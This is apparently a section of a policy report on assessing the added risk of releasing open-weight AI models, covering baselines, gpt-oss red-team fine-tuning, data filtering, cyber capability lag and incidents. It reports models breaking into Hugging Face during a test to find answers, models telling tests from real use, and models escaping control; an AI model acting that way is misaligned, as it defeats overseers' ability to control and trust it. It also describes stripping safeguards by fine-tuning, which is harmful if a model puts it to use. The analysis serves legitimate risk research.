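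In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Michael Chen and Jide Alaga study the baselines in companies' policies for measuring marginal risk. They distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology people had in 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the riskiest models already available. They found that companies did not consistently specify which they used, and they warn that with a post-AI baseline, each model may look safe while the combined danger becomes unacceptable.

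Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, excluded other companies' language models from its baseline to avoid a race to the bottom. It made an exception only for an extreme emergency. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that by October 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI had both allowed themselves to weaken safeguards if a rival with a similarly capable model had weaker ones. OpenAI said it would disclose this publicly and remain more protective than the rival. Four other companies also referred to competitors' models, often vaguely. Williams and colleagues point out that a regulator would be unlikely to relax an airline's safety rules because a competitor had killed more passengers.

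These provisions concern companies' own safeguards, but under them, the release of an open-weight model without effective safeguards could give a closed developer grounds to relax its own. An assessment of the open model that assumes everyone else's behavior stays the same would miss that harm.

Companies that compare themselves with rivals assume that a second risky model adds no risk beyond the first. According to Williams and colleagues, this holds for misuse only if criminals know about the first model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. None of these conditions is certain. A little-known open model that requires expensive chips may be no substitute for a famous one with a convenient app. Accidents are a simpler case because the harm from bad medical advice, for example, is likely to grow with the number of people who use a model that gives it.

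Bengio's group changed its emphasis between its 2025 and 2026 reports. In 2025, the experts described a "high-level consensus" that people should judge openness by marginal risk. Contributors included Bommasani, a leading advocate of the framework, and Casper, one of its friendlier critics. But the experts added that companies or regulators must first settle on a stable level of tolerable risk, or many slight increases could lead to an unacceptably dangerous release. They compared this to a frog failing to notice water slowly heating up. In 2026, they described marginal risk as only "one approach", called it complex in practice, and repeated the warning that small increases can compound.

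A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, warns that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer if others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Such a baseline also gives the whole risk allowance to whoever releases first, and it doesn't show what a regulator would achieve by blocking one model. In the example, nine releases have already raised the risk 55% above its original level, and blocking the tenth would not reduce it.

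Regulators therefore need both the total change in risk since a fixed date, to judge whether the situation is acceptable, and the effect of the next release, to judge how much blocking it would help. The total should also account for better defenses. If each release raised the risk by 5% and better defenses then cut it by 5%, the risk would stay roughly level, because 1.05 × 0.95 is slightly less than 1.

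A total increase is also easier to measure than the smaller increases that make it up, because a 63% rise in crime is much easier to distinguish from chance than a 5% rise. But it is difficult to keep the old baseline usable. An experimenter who wants to limit a group to the tools of 2023 now has to find a way to keep AI answers out of the group's web searches.

The moving baseline is a serious fault in NTIA's test but less damaging to the framework itself, which lets analysts choose a baseline. However, Kapoor and colleagues did not require a running total, so an analyst who follows all six steps for each of ten models could still miss the 63%.

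### Comparing open models with monitored services

The early biology experiments compared people who had a language model with people who had only the internet. Seger and colleagues wanted to compare open release with structured access, in which the developer keeps the weights and controls how people use the model. According to Kim's *The Open-Weight Problem* (2026), a developer who publishes the weights instead usually gives up monitoring, outside filters and a bar on retraining.

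The safeguards inside an open model give little protection because training a model to refuse doesn't remove what it has learned. Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face with "uncensored" or "abliterated" in the name, terms for models whose refusals someone has deliberately removed. He estimates that the best defenses developers can add after training withstand at most a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to measure what a capable team could get out of the weights, and to set lower limits on dangerous abilities for open models than for closed ones. They cite evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous abilities more in larger models than in smaller ones.

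On this view, the 1918 influenza hackathon is more useful than Kapoor and colleagues allowed when they faulted it for having no group with web search alone. It compared a model that refused with one stripped of its safeguards, which is close to the choice between offering a model as a controlled service and publishing its weights.

Measuring the marginal risk of an open model requires comparing it with both web search and a closed model. If web search already supplied everything an attacker needed, removing the safeguards would add nothing. But if a model without safeguards helps people more than web search does, that result doesn't show how much of the help a closed service would have refused. A better experiment would give three groups web search, and also give one of them a monitored closed model and another an open model without safeguards. The difference between those two groups would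 show what publishing the weights adds. Ideally, both would use the same underlying model, so that a difference in ability didn't affect the result.

Defenders of open release reply that safeguards on closed models fail too. According to the *International AI Safety Report: Second Key Update* (2025), skilled attackers get past them about half the time with ten attempts. Semafor cites a New York Times report that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria are using AI, mostly closed models, to plan attacks. Attackers could also steal a closed model's weights. Bengio's group knew of no confirmed public case of such theft by December 2025, but noted that AI data centers may be unable to keep out the most capable attackers, who would then have a frontier model without its outside controls.

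These failures narrow the gap between open and closed models but don't close it. If the ten attempts are independent, a success rate of one-half means that each attempt works about 7% of the time. An attacker who needs 20 separate answers would have to make roughly 300 requests, all of which the company could see. This estimate overstates the protection if a single trick unlocks all the answers or if the company isn't monitoring requests. Still, someone using an open model with its safeguards removed needs no trick and leaves no record with the developer.

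The gap in risk between open and closed models also depends on the kind of misuse. A question about obtaining a pandemic virus looks dangerous, so a monitored service has a fair chance of catching it, but a criminal's request to find a flaw in code can look just like an engineer's. The objection is strong for biological weapons and for sexual images of real people, and weaker for finding software flaws. The marginal-risk framework can accommodate the objection, since Kapoor and colleagues name closed models among the possible baselines. But an analyst who compares a model only with web search has not assessed the effect of publishing its weights.

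### Rare catastrophes and unknown risks

Some disasters are too rare for anyone to learn much from the record. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a release raises the yearly chance of a pandemic that kills 10 million people from 0.1% to 0.2%. That adds an expected 10,000 deaths a year. Yet the chance of avoiding such a pandemic for ten years falls only from 99% to 98%, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence that the release had been safe.

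Özcan and colleagues warn that the dangers of open models may become clear only after a major misuse. They add that public anger could then end openness altogether, which gives supporters of open models their own reason to be careful.

A case-by-case method can also miss effects that span several models or kinds of misuse. Williams and colleagues note that an attacker may do more with two models than with either alone. For example, someone could use a strong closed model for the parts of a task that look innocent and a weaker open one for the parts the closed model refuses. People can also use an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In that case the open release makes the closed model more dangerous, and an analyst who treats the closed model as a fixed baseline will underestimate the harm. An analyst who finds a low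 added risk for each of seven kinds of misuse still needs to estimate the combined risk.

The hardest cases are dangers that nobody has thought of, and Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework covers only known risks. Better testing can uncover some unknown risks, but Tse and colleagues point out that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes test results less reliable.

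Defenders can fairly answer that unknown dangers count against every powerful technology, including closed models. Taken alone, the argument would justify withholding almost anything, and it doesn't establish how long to wait. Withheld models also have unknown benefits. AI Frontiers favors many layers of defense, including banks that block suspicious payments, security firms that repair software and suppliers that control dangerous materials. A company that screens orders for synthetic DNA may stop an attack even if no one foresaw how a model would help with it.

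The objection does support a margin of safety. Experts can roughly estimate the risk of rare disasters that people can describe, and those estimates belong in the total even if no such disaster has been recorded. For dangers that nobody has described, a developer can allow time for them to appear while it still controls access. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, a model from Z.AI, which co-produced their framework. Vetted security partners tested the model first, broader access and an API followed, and the weights came last. This sequence reveals only problems that appear under controlled use, so it will miss what people discover by fine-tuning the weights unless the developer also lets some outsiders fine-tune them before release.

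### Loss of control

Kapoor and colleagues set AI takeover aside as speculative. For critics who consider it the main danger, this excludes most of what they want to discuss. It also obscures a difference in how the risks add up. A second model that can help with a crime may add little risk if criminals already have the first. Williams and colleagues argue that this reasoning is even less likely to hold when the danger comes from the model's own behavior. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one escapes is 1 − 0.99², or almost 2%. Escaped models might also make one another more dangerous.

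The chances may not be independent, however. Developers use similar methods, so if one model turns out to be uncontrollable, the others may be too. Krueger acknowledges this in a footnote he added after a reader challenged the post's claim that one developer's share of the danger must be substantial.

The reader imagined three developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed would decide the outcome, and there was a 90% chance that its system would be unsafe. The probability of disaster is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.2³), or 89.3%. With two developers it is 86.4%, so the third adds just 2.9 percentage points.

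Krueger conceded that the original estimate had been naive, but the example still supports the post's main complaint. The three developers are interchangeable, so each could truthfully say that it adds less than 3 percentage points to the danger the other two would create anyway, even though the total danger is 89%. Marginal contributions don't add up to the total when any one of several actors is enough to cause the harm. Courts have faced a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each company could argue that its carelessness made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable.

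None of this shows that publishing weights makes a takeover more likely than keeping them private. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their guide for that reason, but promise to add it if evidence appears. Publishing could plausibly raise the risk, because a company can shut down its own service if the model misbehaves but can't shut down other people's copies. Bengio's group also notes that developers who build on an open model inherit its flaws, which could include an ability to get around monitoring.

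Some people who consider takeover the greatest danger still opposed campaigning against open weights in 2025. They reasoned that safety researchers outside the big companies need models they can retrain and whose internal activity they can study, and that open models make the public more aware of what AI can do. They accepted that a model able to help amateurs make biological weapons could kill many people. They didn't campaign for the open release of such models, but thought it would probably reduce the risk of takeover by enough to outweigh that harm.

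They expected the balance to reverse once models could greatly speed up AI research, or copy themselves and keep running without human help. The benefit would also shrink if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models, one of the alternatives Seger and colleagues recommend.

Concern about takeover can count for or against open release, depending on how capable the model is and what access researchers already have. Kapoor and colleagues could reasonably leave takeover out when assessing Llama 2. But for an open-weight model that can do much of an AI researcher's work, a low estimate of misuse risk is not enough to show that release is safe.

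## How developers measured added risk before releasing weights

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with downloadable weights since GPT-2. Before the release, five OpenAI researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could, then compared the modified version with models that were already available. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They don't cite Kapoor and colleagues, but they ask much the same question about added risk, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

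### Training gpt-oss to do its worst

Developers of earlier open models had reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. That reveals little about open weights, since anyone can train the refusals away. Wallace and colleagues instead imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good training software and at least a million dollars' worth of computing. They assumed that this attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. (One who could would gain little from the release.)

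The researchers simulated an attacker in two steps. They first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to almost zero without hurting its general ability. They then trained one version for biology and another for cybersecurity using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. The biology version had specialist material and a web browser, and the cybersecurity version was trained on hacking puzzles. OpenAI kept both versions private.

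Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model reaches the High capability threshold in biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual uplift" in creating known biological threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the novices could do without the model, so the threshold includes a marginal comparison. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

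### The results

The table shows the biology version's results on OpenAI's own tests. The expert scores come from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Compared with open-weight models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers about making a biological threat | About equal to all three | Above the experts' 20% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in writing | About equal to Kimi K2 | Above a strong expert (63%), below the experts' consensus (80%) |
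| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 | Below the median expert (42%) |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Significantly better than all three | Below a strong expert (36.4%) |

In the study, this version beat o3 by one point on hands-on knowledge and trailed it on the other three tests. The model card, which covers the final release rather than the slightly earlier copy tested in the study, shows o3 ahead on hands-on knowledge too. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model averaged about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

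Fine-tuning gpt-oss did little to improve its hacking ability. Its score on professional-level hacking puzzles rose slightly, within the margin of error, and ended 3 percentage points below o3's. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. The original model had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as stopping too soon.

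An attacker can also keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimate that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. They think a well-funded group searching source code on its own machines could make that many attempts, but that someone trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in either field, even after this training. The researchers wrote that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier.

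### How the choice of comparison affected the verdict

At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528. Partway through the work, Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and OpenAI added both. It found that these models were already capable enough in biology that gpt-oss would not significantly improve on them. Releasing the same weights a few weeks earlier would therefore have added more risk, although the weights themselves would have been no more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this moving-baseline problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well.

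OpenAI gave marginal harm more weight than it had in earlier releases because it could do little once the weights were public. Seger and colleagues had given the same reason for starting with limited access.

Some of the study's choices probably exaggerate how much risk gpt-oss added. The researchers fine-tuned their own model and gave it a browser but did neither for the three open-weight rivals, so they underestimated the worst case for those models. When they compared the ordinary gpt-oss without a browser, another open model scored at or near its level on most of the biology tests.

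The exception is the test on unpublished procedures, where even the original gpt-oss did significantly better than its rivals. Scientists based that test on procedures they had used themselves and that are not online, so models are unlikely to have memorized the answers. It is therefore arguably the most informative of the four tests, but the finding that gpt-oss added little on "most" tests gives it no extra weight.

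The study also doesn't account for how easy each model is to run or fine-tune. The researchers concede that this could affect marginal risk and that they considered only test scores. The 120-billion-parameter model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, whereas Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and needs far more hardware.

For biology, they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse requests, to approximate what attackers could get from the ordinary version by evading its safeguards. This is a sensible upper limit, but customers never had access to that version, so the comparison can't show how much more help an attacker would get from open weights than from a monitored service.

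In cybersecurity, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. Its low estimate of added risk there rests on gpt-oss's poor hacking ability. This is a firmer basis for release than the existence of equally capable open models, because it doesn't depend on what competitors had already released.

By the standards of the 2024 framework, the study describes the attacker, compares capabilities and states uncertainties well. It includes little about how often such attacks already happen or how well existing defenses would stop them, and it measures test scores rather than harm. Even so, it was far more thorough than what other open developers had reported. OpenAI also let outside experts review its method and acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they marked most urgent.

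### Other developers' rules

Thinking Machines, an American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, adopted a similar test for its Inkling models in July 2026. According to its *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company asked whether releasing the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It ran its own tests, gave four outside organizations early access, and fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk, partly because people could already download models of similar or greater strength.

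Unlike OpenAI, the company considered whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customizing it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. But it describes fine-tuning the model only to remove refusals, not to train it in dangerous skills as OpenAI also did, and it gives no scores. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he expects from American laboratories. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the comparison.

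Under its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, Meta stops developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic attack and Meta can't reduce the risk enough. If a model would help significantly without enabling the whole attack, Meta withholds it until it has reduced the risk. "Uniquely" is a demanding standard for stopping a project, because a model doesn't meet it if another available model can already enable the same attack. The decision may therefore depend on whether Meta counts its rivals' models.

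*Beyond the Binary* notes that Meta published no assessment of its 2025 open-weight models against this framework, though the framework did not commit Meta to publishing one. The omission became more important in August 2026. That month, Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer and said it planned to publish the weights of its flagship, Muse Spark 1.2, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals*.

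Closed developers also compare their models with those of rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI may relax their safeguards when a similarly capable rival has weaker ones, so a single capable open-weight release could lead them, as well as open developers, to loosen their rules.

In the November 2026 guide from Concordia AI and Z.AI, Tse and colleagues make baseline comparison a formal part of risk analysis, citing Kapoor and colleagues. Under the guide, developers should compare a model with existing tools and closed models, and base the amount of testing on the result. A model that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit. One that matches them should go through standardized tests, and one well below them needs only simpler checks.

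The decision to release depends on a separate classification:

- **Green:** the developer can publish the weights, because the risk remains broadly acceptable even if someone removes the safeguards or fine-tunes the model to do harm.
- **Yellow:** the developer should restrict access or widen it in stages.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend the release, because the model has crossed a line such as a specified danger in biology or hacking.

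Separating the two judgments improves on a purely marginal test, because a model can land in the red zone even if a rival is just as dangerous. The guide also tells developers to review the cumulative trend across releases. But it gives no scores for placing a model in a zone. Its testing rule also has a moving baseline, since a model with the same dangerous abilities qualifies for lighter checks as closed models pull further ahead of it.

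Under the guide, developers should also repeat the relevant tests after any material change to the training data, post-training methods, architecture, tool use or release method. For example, Z.AI's own GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and all its gains came from post-training. Yet it scored more than twice as high on tests of exploiting software flaws, so an assessment of GLM-5.2 would have badly underestimated the newer model's ability to exploit them.

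### What the Chinese releases of 2026 disclosed

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives results on ExploitGym, 869 tasks in which a model must turn software flaws into working attacks. With six hours per task, GLM-5.3 completed 130, compared with 70 for Kimi K3, 39 for GLM-5.2 and 293 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol. If Z.AI had considered OpenAI's question of whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models can do, it would have found that it would for this skill.

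Z.AI planned about two weeks of tests with its security partners before publishing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI's newsletter. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before. The article adds that Z.AI published a ledger of 2,436 flaws found in 269 open-source projects. That could help defenders if the projects' maintainers have time to fix them.

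The model card contains no results from the partners' evaluation, from tests of biological knowledge or from malicious fine-tuning. Readers can see roughly how much hacking ability the release added, but not why Z.AI considered that increase acceptable.

Two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), did some of the testing for Kimi K3. Moonshot launched the model on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the two bodies' joint evaluation. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests, and that Moonshot has since released the weights.

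CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on July 8, three weeks after Z.AI had published the weights. By then, the results could be used to warn defenders, but not to change the decision to release the model.

Developers also use the same scores to sell their models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) lists three cybersecurity benchmarks under the model's abilities as an agent, next to tests of programming and office automation. Chinese institutions have done more safety testing than such reports suggest, but outsiders can make little use of it. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.AI). CAICT rated nine of them medium risk. It anonymized most of its reported results, so other developers can't use them as a baseline.

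Developers outside China also report little. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* examined documents for ten widely downloaded language-model families, from American, Chinese and Korean developers among others. Only OpenAI reported testing what happens when someone tampers with the weights. The developers of six families mentioned selecting training data for safety, and none mentioned releasing the model in stages. Developers may have taken precautions they didn't report, but policymakers can't rely on those.

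### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

A developer can also try to reduce the risk by removing dangerous material from the training data. Fine-tuning easily undoes refusal training, but it has to teach the model any dangerous facts that were missing from that data.

The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The filtered models performed much worse on that subject but no worse on unrelated tasks. They resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, while the best safeguards that developers add after training resist a few hundred steps.

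Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. Filtering's main weakness is that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when the researchers gave it a relevant textbook or paper. An open-weight model with a search tool may therefore recover some of what the filter removed, and its developer can't block the search.

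Resistance to thousands of training steps may also be less impressive than it sounds. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that such an attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting the right text could be harder for an attacker, but nobody knows how much of an obstacle that is.

OpenAI had less encouraging results with gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues then compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. After the same training to remove refusals, gpt-oss had about as much biology knowledge as expected for its general ability.

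The two results are compatible because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove a whole subject, while halving the amount of biology still leaves a model plenty to learn from. OpenAI also compared two different models rather than two copies that differed only in their data. The gpt-oss result is therefore weak evidence against thorough filtering, though it is good evidence against assuming that every filter works.

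Later reviews suggest that filtering works best for removing a broad scientific field and less well for narrow topics or habits such as toxic language. It is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filters. Tse and colleagues describe a newer approach in which developers confine certain abilities to separate modules during training, then leave those modules out of the release. Researchers have shown this only at small scale.

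Hacking is a harder case than biology because the knowledge needed to attack software is also needed to repair it, so developers may not want to remove that knowledge from a model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.AI trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practice in controlled environments. According to the model card, its hacking ability then grew faster than Z.AI expected. A developer could reduce the risk by changing what it rewards in training, but this would probably make the model less useful to defenders.

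### What developers can't yet measure

Casper and co-authors from several sides of the debate, including Bommasani, Klyman and Seger, wrote the review of 16 open technical problems. They agree that an assessment of open weights must include tampering but found no standard way to test for it. Test results can change with the training data, the learning rate and the number of steps, and a safeguard that survives one attack may fail against another.

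OpenAI concentrated on fine-tuning, but attackers can also merge two models, delete some of the weights or adjust a model's internal activity as it runs. No existing set of tests covers the full range, and trying every combination would be too expensive. A developer's reported worst case is therefore only the worst result among the attacks it tried. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own study, noting that better tools or further training on the filtered documents might have made gpt-oss more capable.

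The same problem affects the baseline. To compare the worst cases of two open models fairly, a developer would have to attack its competitor's model as thoroughly as its own. OpenAI didn't have the capacity to do this for three rivals in 2025, and people have since published many more models, along with thousands of modified versions. A variant already fine-tuned for hacking could be a stronger baseline than the original, but a developer may not know it exists.

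Developers also can't easily check their predictions after release. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month when the review appeared, and OpenAI can't see what they do with it. Researchers can sometimes infer from the weights alone that one model descends from another, but doing this across Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and current methods work poorly on models with several parents. Watermarks in the weights could help trace models, but ordinary fine-tuning or compression can make them undetectable.

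## Cyber and biological risk as open-weight models neared the frontier

Developers can see little of what people do with published weights, but outsiders can test those weights and study attacks. Kapoor and colleagues tried out Llama 2 when they rated the added risk of automated bug-finding as low. By the end of 2026, outsiders had tested far stronger open-weight models. Whether the rating still holds depends partly on how close open-weight models have come to the best closed models.

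### The gap in months

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares the hacking abilities of two leading open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of older closed models. On 70 short tasks in skills such as reverse engineering and cryptography, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

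AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI is less confident in this result because it has fewer such networks and because a model may stall either when it can't break into the next machine or when it loses track of a long plan. The simulated networks also had no active defenders.

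The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI found in its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

GLM-5.3 followed in August. Lee and Barry (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it led the open-weight models on the group's hacking index. Closed models had reached the same level six to seven months earlier.

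The gap in general ability is usually smaller. In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general index. *Open-weight models*, a page that collects Epoch AI's estimates, gives a lag of around three months for October 2025. It also gives about seven months for a test in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

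Mozilla estimated the lag from the length of tasks that models can complete in half of their attempts, with length measured by how long the tasks take people. The best closed model could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one, and the closed models' limit was doubling every 5.5 months. The lag is therefore 5.5 × log₂(1.74), or about 4.4 months. Open models' limit was doubling faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but a small error in either doubling time would change that estimate a lot.

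The most recent estimate of the lag is also the shortest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score on a general index to the day each open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, had been 95 days behind in July, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on December 1.

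| Source | Date | What the tests measure | Lag of the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI | July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Almost 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| Lee and Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
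| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | 2 months at release, 3 by December |

### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of the lag vary partly because they use different end dates. By December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind instead of 64, although neither it nor the closed model it matched had changed. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Moonshot also offered K3.1 Pro only through its own service for about two weeks before publishing the weights. If the count had ended at the announcement, the lag would have been about 50 days.

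The choice of closed models also matters. Raschka counts only publicly available ones and notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Anthropic never released Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model of April 2026, to the public. An estimate of how long defenders have to prepare should include restricted models, because some defenders have access to them.

Familiar test questions probably inflate open models' scores too. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a gap of four to six months where the questions are public but eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, as Marin did with GSM8K. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspected that Moonshot had tuned Kimi K3 to popular benchmarks at the expense of other abilities. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot,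 but people more sympathetic to open models had similar doubts about the next version. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings*, a podcast with Florian Brand, Lambert (2026) points out that K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index but trailed it by 20 points on a test of scientific work.

Three months is therefore a fair estimate of the lag on general benchmarks, but it is probably too short for hacking. Four to seven months is better supported for hacking, though that lag may not last. AISI warned in July that its result did not predict how soon open models would match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. The longer lag Lee and Barry found in October may partly reflect that jump, though they used a different scale.

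The open models were also much cheaper. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI estimated a cost per task of $12.50 for Claude and $0.28 for DeepSeek at advertised prices. An attacker with a fixed budget could make about 45 attempts with the open model for each one with the closed model, which makes up for some lack of skill.

### Which models attackers used

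In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no criminal who had successfully used an open model to find software flaws. Since then, people have blamed AI for many attacks, but the best-documented ones involved closed models. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services to the US government, lists an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in late 2025, in which hackers used Claude for nearly all the work. Its next case is a July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI has said that its own models broke in during a test to look for the answers, and that Hugging Face's staff used open-source models to investigate.

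In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, Axios reported. An agent is a program that lets a model use tools and act over many steps. An open-source agent can run on a closed model, so the report doesn't establish that the attackers used open weights.

Incidents multiplied in October, and the most serious was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language used on nearly 70% of websites. They let an attacker take over a server without a password. Defenders found the flaws using closed models. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that the security firm Calif found the first flaw in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit OpenAI paid for. Google's security company Wiz found the flaws independently some weeks later, using the same model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

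*AI found the flaw. Hackers found the leak* (Simon and Roose, 2026) reports that hackers attacked after news of the flaws leaked. It doesn't name any model that the hackers used. At the end of the month, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. According to Binance's investigation, the thieves used fake job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal argued that the rest of the theft needed no AI.

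| Incident | AI involved | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, reported late 2025 | Claude | No |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | OpenAI's own models | Only in the defense |
| Attack on Taiwan's government, August 2026 | Open-source agents, model not named | Unclear |
| Discovery of PHP2Shell, August to October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon | No |
| Attacks on PHP websites, October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
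| GitLab flaw and breach at LiteLLM, October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Binance theft, October 2026 | One of Binance's own tools | Unclear |

This record overrepresents closed models. Anthropic could report the espionage campaign because the hackers were using its service, but someone who runs GLM-5.3 on rented chips leaves no trace with Z.AI. Investigators would have to find evidence of the model on the victim's machines or the attacker's. The lack of a confirmed case with open weights is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it was in 2024, when the models were too weak to help much with such attacks.

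Hardware is not much of an obstacle either. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer, but a criminal doesn't have to run it at home. Lambert and Brand point to companies that rent out models with the refusals already removed, including a version of DeepSeek.

Criminals may have had little need for new flaws. Sanabria (2026), in *There’s now a Cyber Weapon Index*, wrote in September that attackers were using AI for phishing messages, fake websites and some attack operations, but saw little evidence that they commonly used it to create exploits for unknown flaws. Flaws that were years old still worked well enough. If that is right, a more capable model adds little to ordinary crime until defenders fix the old flaws.

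### What defenders did with their head start

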